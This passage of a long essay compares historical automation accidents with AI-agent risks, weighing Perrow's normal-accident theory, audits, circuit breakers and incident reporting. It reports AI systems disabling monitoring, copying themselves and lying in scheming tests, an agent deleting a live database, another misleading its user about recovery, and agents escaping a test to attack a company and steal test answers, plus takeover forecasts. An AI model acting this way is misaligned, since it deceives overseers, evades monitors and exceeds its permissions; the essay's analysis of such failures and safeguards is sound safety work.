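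Anthropic found no sign in the four cases that the models had tried to hide their actions, worked with other agents or pursued any goal beyond the exercise. However, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when its questioners told it that no outside observer would see the answers. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it has agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access for a separate investigation.

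A set-up error cannot explain every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. If the simulation is treated as a single test, the formula from the "hot mess" paper gives Mythos 5 a bias² of 0.64, a variance of 0.16 and an incoherence of only 0.2. Its failure was mostly consistent, which is evidence against calling it an accident. The newer models would have an incoherence of 0.7, closer to a hot mess, but only because they fail less often. Their failure rates may not apply to real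 systems, because they acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

A system can fail consistently without having a hidden goal. The models never stopped trying to complete the exercise people had set them. They behaved more like a steamboat owner who kept the fires burning at the landing to save time than like a saboteur.

### Deception and the warning of a takeover

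Tests of other models have produced clearer deception. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, gave models a goal and let them find documents about plans to monitor or replace them. Some models switched off the monitoring or tried to copy themselves to another server, and some then lied about it. After OpenAI's o1 schemed in this way, it gave deceptive answers to more than 85 per cent of follow-up questions.

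The researchers had usually told the models to pursue their goal above everything else, so the results do not show how often models scheme in ordinary use. But a muddled model would be unlikely to stick to a false story under questioning. Doing so requires consistency within a single attempt, which the "hot mess" experiments did not measure. The Claude models in the security tests were also consistent in this way, since each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work on one exercise.

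In November 2026 the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as meaning that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, which tries to make AI do what people intend, and he recently joined the company's board. He gave a long interview that month as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

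His estimates are for different events and are easy to mix up. He puts the chance of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Patel reports him as seeing a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives his chance of a disastrous outcome as 50 per cent if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If the two one-year figures rest on the same assumptions, they imply about a 30 per cent chance that such an AI, if it existed, would take over within the year (10 ÷ 33).

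These are one expert's judgements, and nobody can check them against past takeovers. They still deserve attention because Christiano knows the field well and is warning about work his own organisation does. Results from the weaker models of 2025 cannot rule out what he fears from much stronger ones.

Christiano and the "hot mess" researchers also both worry about reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe their own tasks were largely free of it, but they worry that consistent errors from badly chosen training objectives could come to dominate as models improve. Christiano expects that fixing reward hacking will help with the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

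### Whether an AI agent can be the villain

If a model disables its monitoring and then lies about it, the best way to predict what it will do next is to treat it as having a purpose, whatever is going on inside it. Blame requires more than that, and if Cooper and colleagues are right about machines, an agent could cause harm on purpose without being guilty.

Calling the agent a wrongdoer would not excuse the people who trained it, gave it access, or may have known that similar models had behaved recklessly. Even if no person intended a takeover by AI agents, the people responsible could still have been negligent or have accepted a known risk on everyone else's behalf.

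In preventing harm, an AI agent's purpose matters more than its guilt. An inspector may misjudge a boiler, but the boiler cannot persuade him that it is safe. Anthropic found that one type of automatic monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. There is no good evidence that the model wrote its reasoning to fool a monitor, but a model that was trying to fool one could exploit the same weakness.

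The accident model therefore explains how the Claude models came to be online better than it explains what they did there. They got online because of a wrong setting and a division of work between two organisations, and both causes would fit easily among the older cases. But unlike any boiler or relay, the models had evidence that they were about to do harm and found reasons to discount it.

### Losing influence with no AI seeking power

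*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever schemed. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more, though it is less visible, that these systems have always needed people to do the work.

In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. Most consumers have money to spend because they can do useful work. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human oversight will lose business to those that do not. Wages will shrink, and people will have less power as customers and as workers who can strike.

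Governments could change in a similar way. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. States that depend on oil revenue have less reason to do so, as would a state that depended on taxes from AI companies. Rulers have also needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and automated forces would remove that check.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state protected people from the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI.

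At first, people could grow richer while having less and less say in what the economy produced. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities.

A company that kept people in charge would hurt itself without changing the overall direction, like a fund that refused to sell in the 1987 crash.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

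*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on LessWrong, argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines, so income would go to the owners and governments could tax it. The result would probably be that a few people became extremely powerful, rather than that humanity as a whole lost power. The author also questions how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if honest AI advisers were warning them about it, and guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

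This is a good objection to the claim that all people would lose influence, but it gives people outside the small group little reassurance. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, and people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, although he has no say in how the government spends it. But the example also counts against the idea that such a loss would go unnoticed, because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution.

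The notes also argue that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true of a trustworthy AI, but it leaves open whether people could take the decisions back if handing them over proved to be a mistake.

Another argument in the notes is that a slow problem leaves time to respond as it emerges. That time helps only if people use it. After Captain Tyler criticised the five-minute interval between trains, Parliament took 33 years to make the block system enforceable. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to correct than the train interval, because people would be losing the votes, wages and bargaining power they might use to respond.

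Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, but he notes that people who see their position weakening may organise against it. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI may cause the greatest upheavals before the technology arrives, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competition to gradually weaken it and give few concrete examples of how it would fail.

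Labour's share of income offers a partial test. It has stayed near 60 per cent through several waves of automation, so a lasting fall would suggest that AI differs from earlier technologies. If voters or unions then reversed the fall, Jedlička's criticism would look right, but if they tried repeatedly and failed, the gradual disempowerment argument would be much stronger.

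## What the cases share and where they differ

The time people have to step in ranges from the nine seconds in which the agent at PocketOS deleted a live database to the years that gradual disempowerment would take. The other accidents fall in between. The table compares ten accidents by the five questions.

| Accident | What people handed over | What they could not see | Time to step in | Who already knew of the danger | Who took the blame |
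|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Water supply | Water level above the flues | The length of a stop | Rivermen, and Congress by 1832 | Mostly engineers |
| Clayton Tunnel, 1861 | Setting a signal to danger | Which trains were in the tunnel | Seconds, then a few minutes | A government inspector | The assistant station master |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Starting the emergency cooling | Water level over the core | Over two hours | Engineers at the manufacturer | Mostly the operators |
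| Stock market crash, 1987 | Decisions to sell | How much other funds would sell | A weekend, then hours | The SEC and some academics | Portfolio insurers |
| Ohio blackout, 2003 | Raising alarms, disconnecting lines | Which lines had failed | About an hour | The utility, about its alarms | The utility |
| Flash crash, 2010 | One large sale | How often the same contracts changed hands | About ten minutes | Nobody, specifically | The fund, then Navinder Sarao |
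| Knight Capital, 2012 | Sending orders | Old code running on one server | 45 minutes | Nobody, but a similar error had cost it $7.5 million | The company |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Pushing the nose down | That MCAS existed | Nine minutes on the first flight | Some Boeing employees | Pilots, then Boeing |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Protecting power stations | That some plants would disconnect early | 20 seconds, after two hours of unstable voltage | The industry, in part | Still in dispute |
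| PocketOS, 2026 | A routine repair | What the agent's token could delete | Nine seconds | The hosting company | The hosting company and the coding tool |

### Time, hidden information and warnings

Having more time did not reliably help. The operators at Three Mile Island and in Ohio had an hour or more but lacked the right information. In Spain and at PocketOS, the last seconds were too short for anyone to use better information. The time available has also not steadily shrunk over the years. Killick had seconds to stop a train in 1861, while Knight's engineers had 45 minutes in 2012.

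The cases also differ in the kind of information that was hidden. At Three Mile Island, a gauge showing how much water covered the core might have shown operators what they were missing. No instrument inside a single fund could have done this in 1987, because each fund knew only its own plans and nobody knew the total. The flash crash had the same problem. Somebody needs the right to collect everyone's figures to find the total, and must do so before the market moves.

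In most of the ten cases, someone had noticed at least part of the danger beforehand. This gives some support to Kroll and colleagues' argument that such hazards are usually well known. But investigators search hard for warnings after an accident, and hardly anyone collects warnings about accidents that never happened.

Blame often fell first on the person nearest the controls. Charles Perrow suggests in *Accidents, Normal* that this happens because, if the operators were at fault, the organisation needs only better operators, which costs less than redesigning the system. But the official reports on Ohio and Knight mainly blamed the companies.

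### Perrow's argument

Perrow's theory of normal accidents is the best-known attempt to explain what such disasters have in common. It has roughly six steps:

1. Nothing that people build or run is perfect, so designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail from time to time.
2. In a complex system, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody foresaw. The safeguards do not stop the combination, and the operators cannot make sense of it.
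3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before they work it out.
4. Complexity calls for decentralised management, because only the people closest to the equipment can interpret strange events. Tight coupling calls for central control, because the response must be fast and only those at the top can see the whole system.
5. An organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised.
6. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have a serious accident sooner or later, however hard its managers try.

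The fifth step is the least secure. Perrow himself says only that combining the two is "difficult, and perhaps impossible".

We also can't tell from this conclusion how soon the accident will come. Suppose a nuclear plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. Over 40 years, the chance is about 0.4 per cent (1 − 0.9999^40), so the plant's owner could reasonably expect never to see one. But if 400 such plants each run for 40 years, the chance of at least one accident is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.9999^16,000). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that inevitability makes no practical difference if the accident is likely to come long after the system has closed. That may reassure the owner of one plant, but a government that licenses hundreds would probably see an accident while they are still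 running.

Perrow would abandon, shrink or redesign some complex and tightly coupled systems, namely those that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. His policy therefore depends on both how likely an accident is and how much harm it could do.

### The high-reliability reply

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley began studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. Karl Weick soon joined them, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accepted that experience seemed to support the idea of normal accidents, but they pointed to three apparent exceptions: air traffic control, the US Navy's aircraft carriers and grid management at the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric.

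They challenge Perrow's fifth step by arguing that an organisation can teach everyone the same aims and habits, then trust the people on the spot to decide. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Weick and his colleagues later listed the habits that matter, including a preoccupation with failure and a reluctance to accept simple explanations.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that letting a sailor call off a landing on an aircraft carrier works because doing so is almost always safe, so the sailor does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, however, pilots who abandoned a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Edward Frederick at Three Mile Island also had the authority to act on the spot, and he used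 it to cut the cooling.

Carriers have become safer. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these totals are not adjusted for how much the Navy flew. Leveson and colleagues list improvements to the ships, such as angled flight decks and mirrors that guide pilots down, so good habits probably do not explain the whole decline.

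Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two schools. In their account, a reliable organisation slowly drifts away from its written procedures, which does little harm as long as its parts don't need to coordinate closely. Then something unusual requires close coordination, and people discover they can no longer manage it. Clayton Tunnel fits this account well. Staff at Brighton had been shortening the gaps between trains for some time, and when the signal stuck, the two signalmen had only an ambiguous telegraph to coordinate with.

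### Sagan's evidence on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the accidents and near misses of the American nuclear forces, which had as much reason to be reliable as any organisation. In *The limits of safety*, he found that backup systems, strict discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. *Limits of safety*, a conference summary of his research, gives three reasons. Backups can share a hidden weakness, so one cause can disable them all. Failures spread quickly between tightly coupled parts. People also protect the interests of their own unit, which limits what they learn from mistakes.

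FirstEnergy's main and backup servers illustrate the first of these, as they failed in turn while running the same stalled alarm program. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, gives an example of the third from the 1970s, when the US Air Force resisted extra safety devices for its warheads because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

Borrie also describes some of the near misses. In 1961 a B-52 bomber dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One began its detonation sequence, and a single low-voltage switch stopped it after the other safety systems had failed. In November 1979 American warning computers treated data from a training tape as a real Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm.

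Leveson and colleagues point out that such a record can reflect either luck or effective defences. Goldsboro looks like luck, since only one switch was left to prevent a detonation. The false alarms look more like effective defences, because people checked the warnings and did not launch missiles.

A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No nuclear weapon has gone off by accident in about 80 years, but even if the chance of an accidental explosion were 1 per cent every year, there would be a 45 per cent chance of 80 years without one (0.99^80 ≈ 0.45). We can therefore learn more from near misses. Sagan concluded that people who say the weapons are safe should have to prove it.

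### Whether complexity is a choice of design

Leveson and colleagues accept that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, but they object that Perrow treats these properties as belonging to whole industries, when engineers often choose them. American nuclear plants resembled one another because the country had in effect settled on one basic design. Under Perrow's theory, nuclear power itself is dangerous, but the evidence may show only that reactors of this design are dangerous.

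They also argue that Perrow's classification predicts accident rates badly. He rates aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airlines have very few accidents. He rates manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled, yet oil refineries and chemical plants have many. The second example is unfair, because Perrow lists chemical plants among his complex and tightly coupled systems. He also claims only that such systems have a particular kind of accident, and he expects mines and factories to have plenty of ordinary ones.

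Leveson and colleagues make a stronger objection when they argue that Perrow's reasoning is circular. They quote a footnote in which he concedes that he may have placed systems on his chart partly by how many accidents he thought they had. If he classed systems as loosely coupled partly because they seemed to have few accidents, then his finding that loosely coupled systems have few accidents proves nothing.

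Perrow is also pessimistic partly because he thinks safety measures add complexity. Some backups do. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, according to Dulac and colleagues, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also use less dangerous materials, separate parts that need not be connected, or fit interlocks, and these changes often make a system simpler. Engineers also don't have to foresee every accident, since a shipbuilder, for example, can provide lifeboats without knowing what will sink the ship.

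The two sides are closer in practice than their debate suggests. Perrow writes that Canadian reactors are reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient. Leveson and colleagues agree that simpler, looser designs often cost more or do less. If so, accidents are inevitable only when nobody will accept the higher cost or lower performance of a safer design. This is less bleak than Perrow's conclusion but not very reassuring, because steamboat owners, railway companies and Boeing all had competitors, which can discourage both.

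### Which of the accidents were normal

Perrow reserves the term "normal accident" for accidents in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on military software, applies a similar test to an American Patriot battery's failure in 1991 to stop an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer lost precision the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted that anyone would leave the computer running so long. The article concludes that the accident was not normal, because people understood the cause and had a remedy.

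Few of the ten accidents in the table pass this test. The flash crash comes closest. The fund chose a poor way to sell, but the collapse came from the reactions of thousands of traders, and no single firm could have foreseen it. The Iberian blackout partly fits because many plants and rules interacted, though some generators had broken the rules. In the 1987 crash, the danger came from the interaction between funds, but people had publicly described it beforehand.

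Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory poorly, even though he built the theory on it. He describes four failures that the operators could have handled one at a time but not together, and says the designers had not imagined that steam could cause misleading instrument readings. Perrow was right about what the operators could understand that morning, but the Davis-Besse incident and Bert Dunn's memo show that others already knew of the danger.

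Knight Capital's loss looks like the result of plain neglect. Its old and new code combined in a somewhat complex way, but a second check or an automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss. Complexity explains the steamboat boilers and the 737 MAX no better, because each had a known weakness that could cause disaster largely by itself, a dry flue in the boilers and a single faulty sensor in the plane.

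Perrow could reply that a large organisation produces so many memos that investigators can nearly always find one that predicted the disaster. If any earlier warning rules out a normal accident, almost no accident would count as one. It would be fairer to ask whether a clear warning reached people who could easily have acted on it. By that test, Three Mile Island and Knight still don't count as normal accidents, because a page of advice or a second check would have taken very little effort.

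*Machine Failing* adds that both Perrow and the high-reliability school start their analysis too late, when an organisation is already using the system. It argues that many military software accidents begin years earlier, when contractors write programs with little advice from the people who will use them. The MAX case partly supports this, since Boeing designed MCAS around mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react.

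### The theory applied to AI

Williams and Yampolskiy counted 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures in 2021 and found malicious intent in eight. They argued that giving AI a larger role would make systems harder to understand and so cause more normal accidents. They also warned that an AI that gives a misleading explanation of a fault is worse than one that only reports the fault. Replit's agent later misled Jason Lemkin in this way when it told him that he could not restore his data.

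In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) placed AI on Perrow's chart. They judged it complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, and they expected the coupling to grow. They also considered AI risky because it is easy to obtain, unlike a nuclear reactor, and because it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

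Their paper's claim that AI could not start on tasks nobody had designed it for is already out of date, because the agent at PocketOS went from fixing a login problem to deleting a disk. The paper also presents Chernobyl as the kind of accident Perrow described, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) correctly notes that Perrow blamed it on serious mistakes by management.

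Later work uses the theory more cautiously. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses it to separate risks that follow a simple chain of causes from those that arise through feedback and interaction, and recommends different methods for each. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that anyone applying Perrow to a particular use of AI must show which interactions matter. This requirement is useful because it is easy to call a model complex and predict disaster without explaining how it would happen.

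The PocketOS accident can be explained this way. A mismatched login, a stray token and backups kept on the same disk combined in a way nobody had planned, which resembles Perrow's complex interaction. But the tight coupling was a choice, because Railway already delayed deletions made through its website. On this point, the case supports Leveson's view more than Perrow's.

Her remedy is less useful for the model itself. Engineers can separate a test database from a live one, but nobody knows how to simplify a large language model so that people can follow its reasons. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a blog post from August 2026, describes what might happen if companies let agents deal with faults before calling a person. An agent might try several repairs for a problem it cannot solve and make things worse. Engineers would then have to work out both the original fault and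 what the agent had done, perhaps while it was still attempting repairs. This is a prediction, but Knight's engineers made the firm's losses worse in much the same way, with no AI involved.

### The systems that worked

All ten accidents are in the table because something went wrong. The table omits the many systems that worked after people handed them control, and without those we cannot tell which features cause disasters. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 organisations automate something dangerous, and 900 of them are under commercial pressure.

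| | Organisations | Disasters | Disaster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under commercial pressure | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Not under pressure | 100 | 1 | 1% |

Commercial pressure made no difference, according to the full figures. It was present in nine of the ten disasters, so someone who studied only those might well call it the cause.

Barkett and colleagues trace three disasters to the same four pressures and then find those pressures in AI companies. They say that they chose well-documented cases, and that these show how such pressures work, "not how often they end in failure". They also admit that their evidence would look much the same if AI companies were learning from experience. These admissions are hard to reconcile with their claim that AI companies are predisposed to fail.

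Researchers in the high-reliability school made the opposite mistake by choosing successes. They did not show that organisations with the same habits never have disasters. Pacific Gas & Electric, one of their three examples, pleaded guilty in 2020 to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after one of its worn-out power lines started a wildfire. The researchers had studied how the company ran its grid rather than how it maintained its lines, but the good practices they found evidently did not protect the whole company.

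Perrow notes that hundreds of chemical plants could have caused a disaster like Bhopal, but only one did. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because a catastrophe also requires other conditions, such as the wrong wind and a crowded neighbourhood that gets no warning. A plant can therefore be very dangerous and still have a good record, and studying Bhopal alone would be misleading.

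The date change in 2000 was a rare chance to test such fears in advance. Many experts worried that computers unable to handle the new date would cause others to fail. Perrow writes that there were many failures but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. The test was imperfect because people had already spent years repairing the software, but it is still evidence against assuming that a large network of computers must collapse when parts of it fail.

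A selection of disasters can still prove that a kind of accident is possible and show how it happened. To learn how likely it is, researchers also need to count the safe cases, as the steamboat study did by dividing explosions by all the miles people travelled. Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test whether AI companies are learning or drifting without waiting for a disaster. Researchers would track changes in each company's published safety policies. They would expect a company that is learning to revise its policies in response to new safety information, and one that is drifting to loosen them when a competitor moves ahead.

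## Which safeguards worked, and which could work for AI agents

The most convincing evidence for a safeguard comes from comparing similar systems with and without it. Accidents rarely allow this, but two radiation machines of the 1980s came close. Both had the same software error, but only one had hardware that could override the software.

### Hard limits outside the controlling software

The Therac-25 treated cancer with a beam of electrons. For tumours near the skin, magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target that turned it into X-rays, and a metal cone evened out the X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

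Makers of radiation therapy machines had traditionally fitted hardware interlocks to prevent overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) replaced many of these with software checks on the Therac-25, as Leveson (1995) recounts in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*.

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and quickly pressed return to accept the other entries. The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets and did not register corrections made during that time, but the screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and reported a dose far below the one she had requested. The manual did not explain the message. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to continue.

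The patient, who died five months after the treatment, should have received 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he received 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much. The sensors had read low because the beam was too strong for them to measure. The operator couldn't see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

Between 1985 and 1987, the eleven Therac-25s in use gave six people radiation overdoses. The older Therac-20 contained the software error behind the Tyler accident but injured nobody. It had kept the hardware interlocks that the Therac-25 lacked. The machines differed in other ways too, but the interlocks seem to be the most direct explanation for the difference in injuries.

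The interlocks' one drawback was that they hid the error, so nobody noticed it in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. AECL took the software's good record as proof that it was safe. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. After the accidents, the company added hardware safeguards to the Therac-25.

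For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a limit on what its passwords and permissions allow. Replit's separate databases and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions are limits of this kind. But agents sometimes look for ways around their limits, whereas the Therac-25's software never tried to get around an interlock. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents used a software flaw to get from an internal test onto the internet, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

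A permission limit is usually software, so it can contain flaws that a capable agent will find. It is strongest when the agent has no way to reach what the limit protects, as with a backup in a separate account whose password is stored nowhere the agent can read.

American state laws on the most advanced models do not require such limits. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to keep a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without that requirement. According to an analysis written for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 would only have required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

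### Automatic halts

The market-wide circuit breakers introduced after the 1987 crash first halted trading on 27 October 1997. At the time, they were triggered when the Dow fell by 350 points and again when it had fallen by 550. The first halt lasted half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow took less than half an hour to reach the 550-point threshold, which closed the market for the day. It had lost 7.2 per cent, about a third of its percentage loss on 19 October 1987. Share prices had risen so much that a fixed number of points had become too sensitive a trigger.

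The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds, but set them so high that the flash crash of 2010 did not trigger a trading halt. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7 per cent and added price limits for individual shares.

In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the new threshold triggered 15-minute trading halts on four days. A working group of exchanges and investment firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. Their conclusion is weak evidence because the exchanges were judging their own rule and nobody can know how those days would have gone without it. On three of the four days, the S&P 500 closed below its level at the halt, but a halt can work even if buyers then decide that prices should be lower.

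China's experience was much worse. From 1 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall or rise in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move ended it for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it hit the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt. The whole session, including that halt, lasted less than half an hour. The regulator withdrew the rule that evening, after four trading days, because it thought the harm outweighed the benefit.

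The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. In the mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), the prospect of a halt lowers prices and makes them more volatile as they near the threshold. The Chinese falls also had other causes. Investors were worried about the economy and the currency, and on 11 January the index again fell by about 5 per cent with no circuit breaker in force.

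A similar rule could suspend an AI agent once it had deleted a certain number of records or spent a certain sum. Such a rule would have prevented most of Knight Capital's loss in 2012. With many agents, the threshold would have to apply to their combined actions, because hundreds of agents could each stay below an individual limit. An agent trained to finish its tasks might also learn to work around a threshold it knew about, much as Chinese investors hurried to sell before the market reached the next threshold. Stopping an agent is not always safe, either. An agent halted while moving a database might leave the data split between the old and new locations, just as a melted safety plate could leave a steamboat without power in a strong current.

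California legislators have proposed limits on the whole AI industry. SB 27, introduced on 7 December 2026, would make companies wait before using new models for AI research and could limit how fast capabilities advance, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*. These limits would give people more time to find problems, but they would not stop an agent already doing damage.

### Inspection, licensing and outside audits

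Steamboat inspections seem to have failed after 1838, when inspectors relied on fees from boat owners for their income, but worked after 1852, when boilers had to pass a pressure test. Two modern experiments give firmer evidence on both points.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that it could have chosen but didn't. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent. That is a modest effect, but random selection makes it unlikely that the inspected workplaces were already safer.

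Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

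AI companies are in roughly the same position as the Gujarat factories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside assessments that depend on private contracts, with developers able to influence their timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. The proposal would also stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and it calls for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits. The Gujarat results suggest that how auditors are paid matters at least as much as their technical skill.

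A boiler that passed its test was probably sound for months, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The researchers therefore want automatic monitoring between audits and a new review after any major release or serious incident. AI auditors also have no test as clear as the boiler test, in which the boiler either held the pressure or burst.

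California has moved towards audits in stages. The draft of SB 53 that the Assembly analysed included annual outside audits, but the final law did not. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set up a system of state-recognised AI auditors, making California the third state with such a law after Connecticut and Virginia, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December, would go further by having independent safety auditors work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

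Auditors inside a company would see much more than visiting auditors, but they might come to share its assumptions. Boeing employees could certify the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and one of them agreed to the plan to play down its new software. It therefore matters who would employ AB 1's auditors and who could dismiss them.

The 1852 Act required steamboat engineers to pass an examination to get a license. No American state licenses AI developers this way. New York will require large developers to register, but registration does not involve an examination.

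### Independent investigation and reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington in cloud descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

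The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes identifying details, then publishes many of the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

The system has received well over a million reports, but it's unclear how many lives they saved. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, radar and training improved over the same period. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports also doesn't measure how common a problem is. The strongest argument for the system is a case like the TWA crash, where one crew already had the information that another needed.

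Reports are useful only if they are complete and someone acts on them. The captain who landed a Lion Air 737 MAX the night before it crashed did not report that his crew had needed the cutout switches. AECL did not properly investigate reports of injuries. When the hospital physicist in Tyler asked about other overdoses, AECL staff told him they knew of none, although the company knew about an accident seven months earlier in which a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had been overdosed.

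California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring AI developers to report incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares two of these laws with the European Union AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
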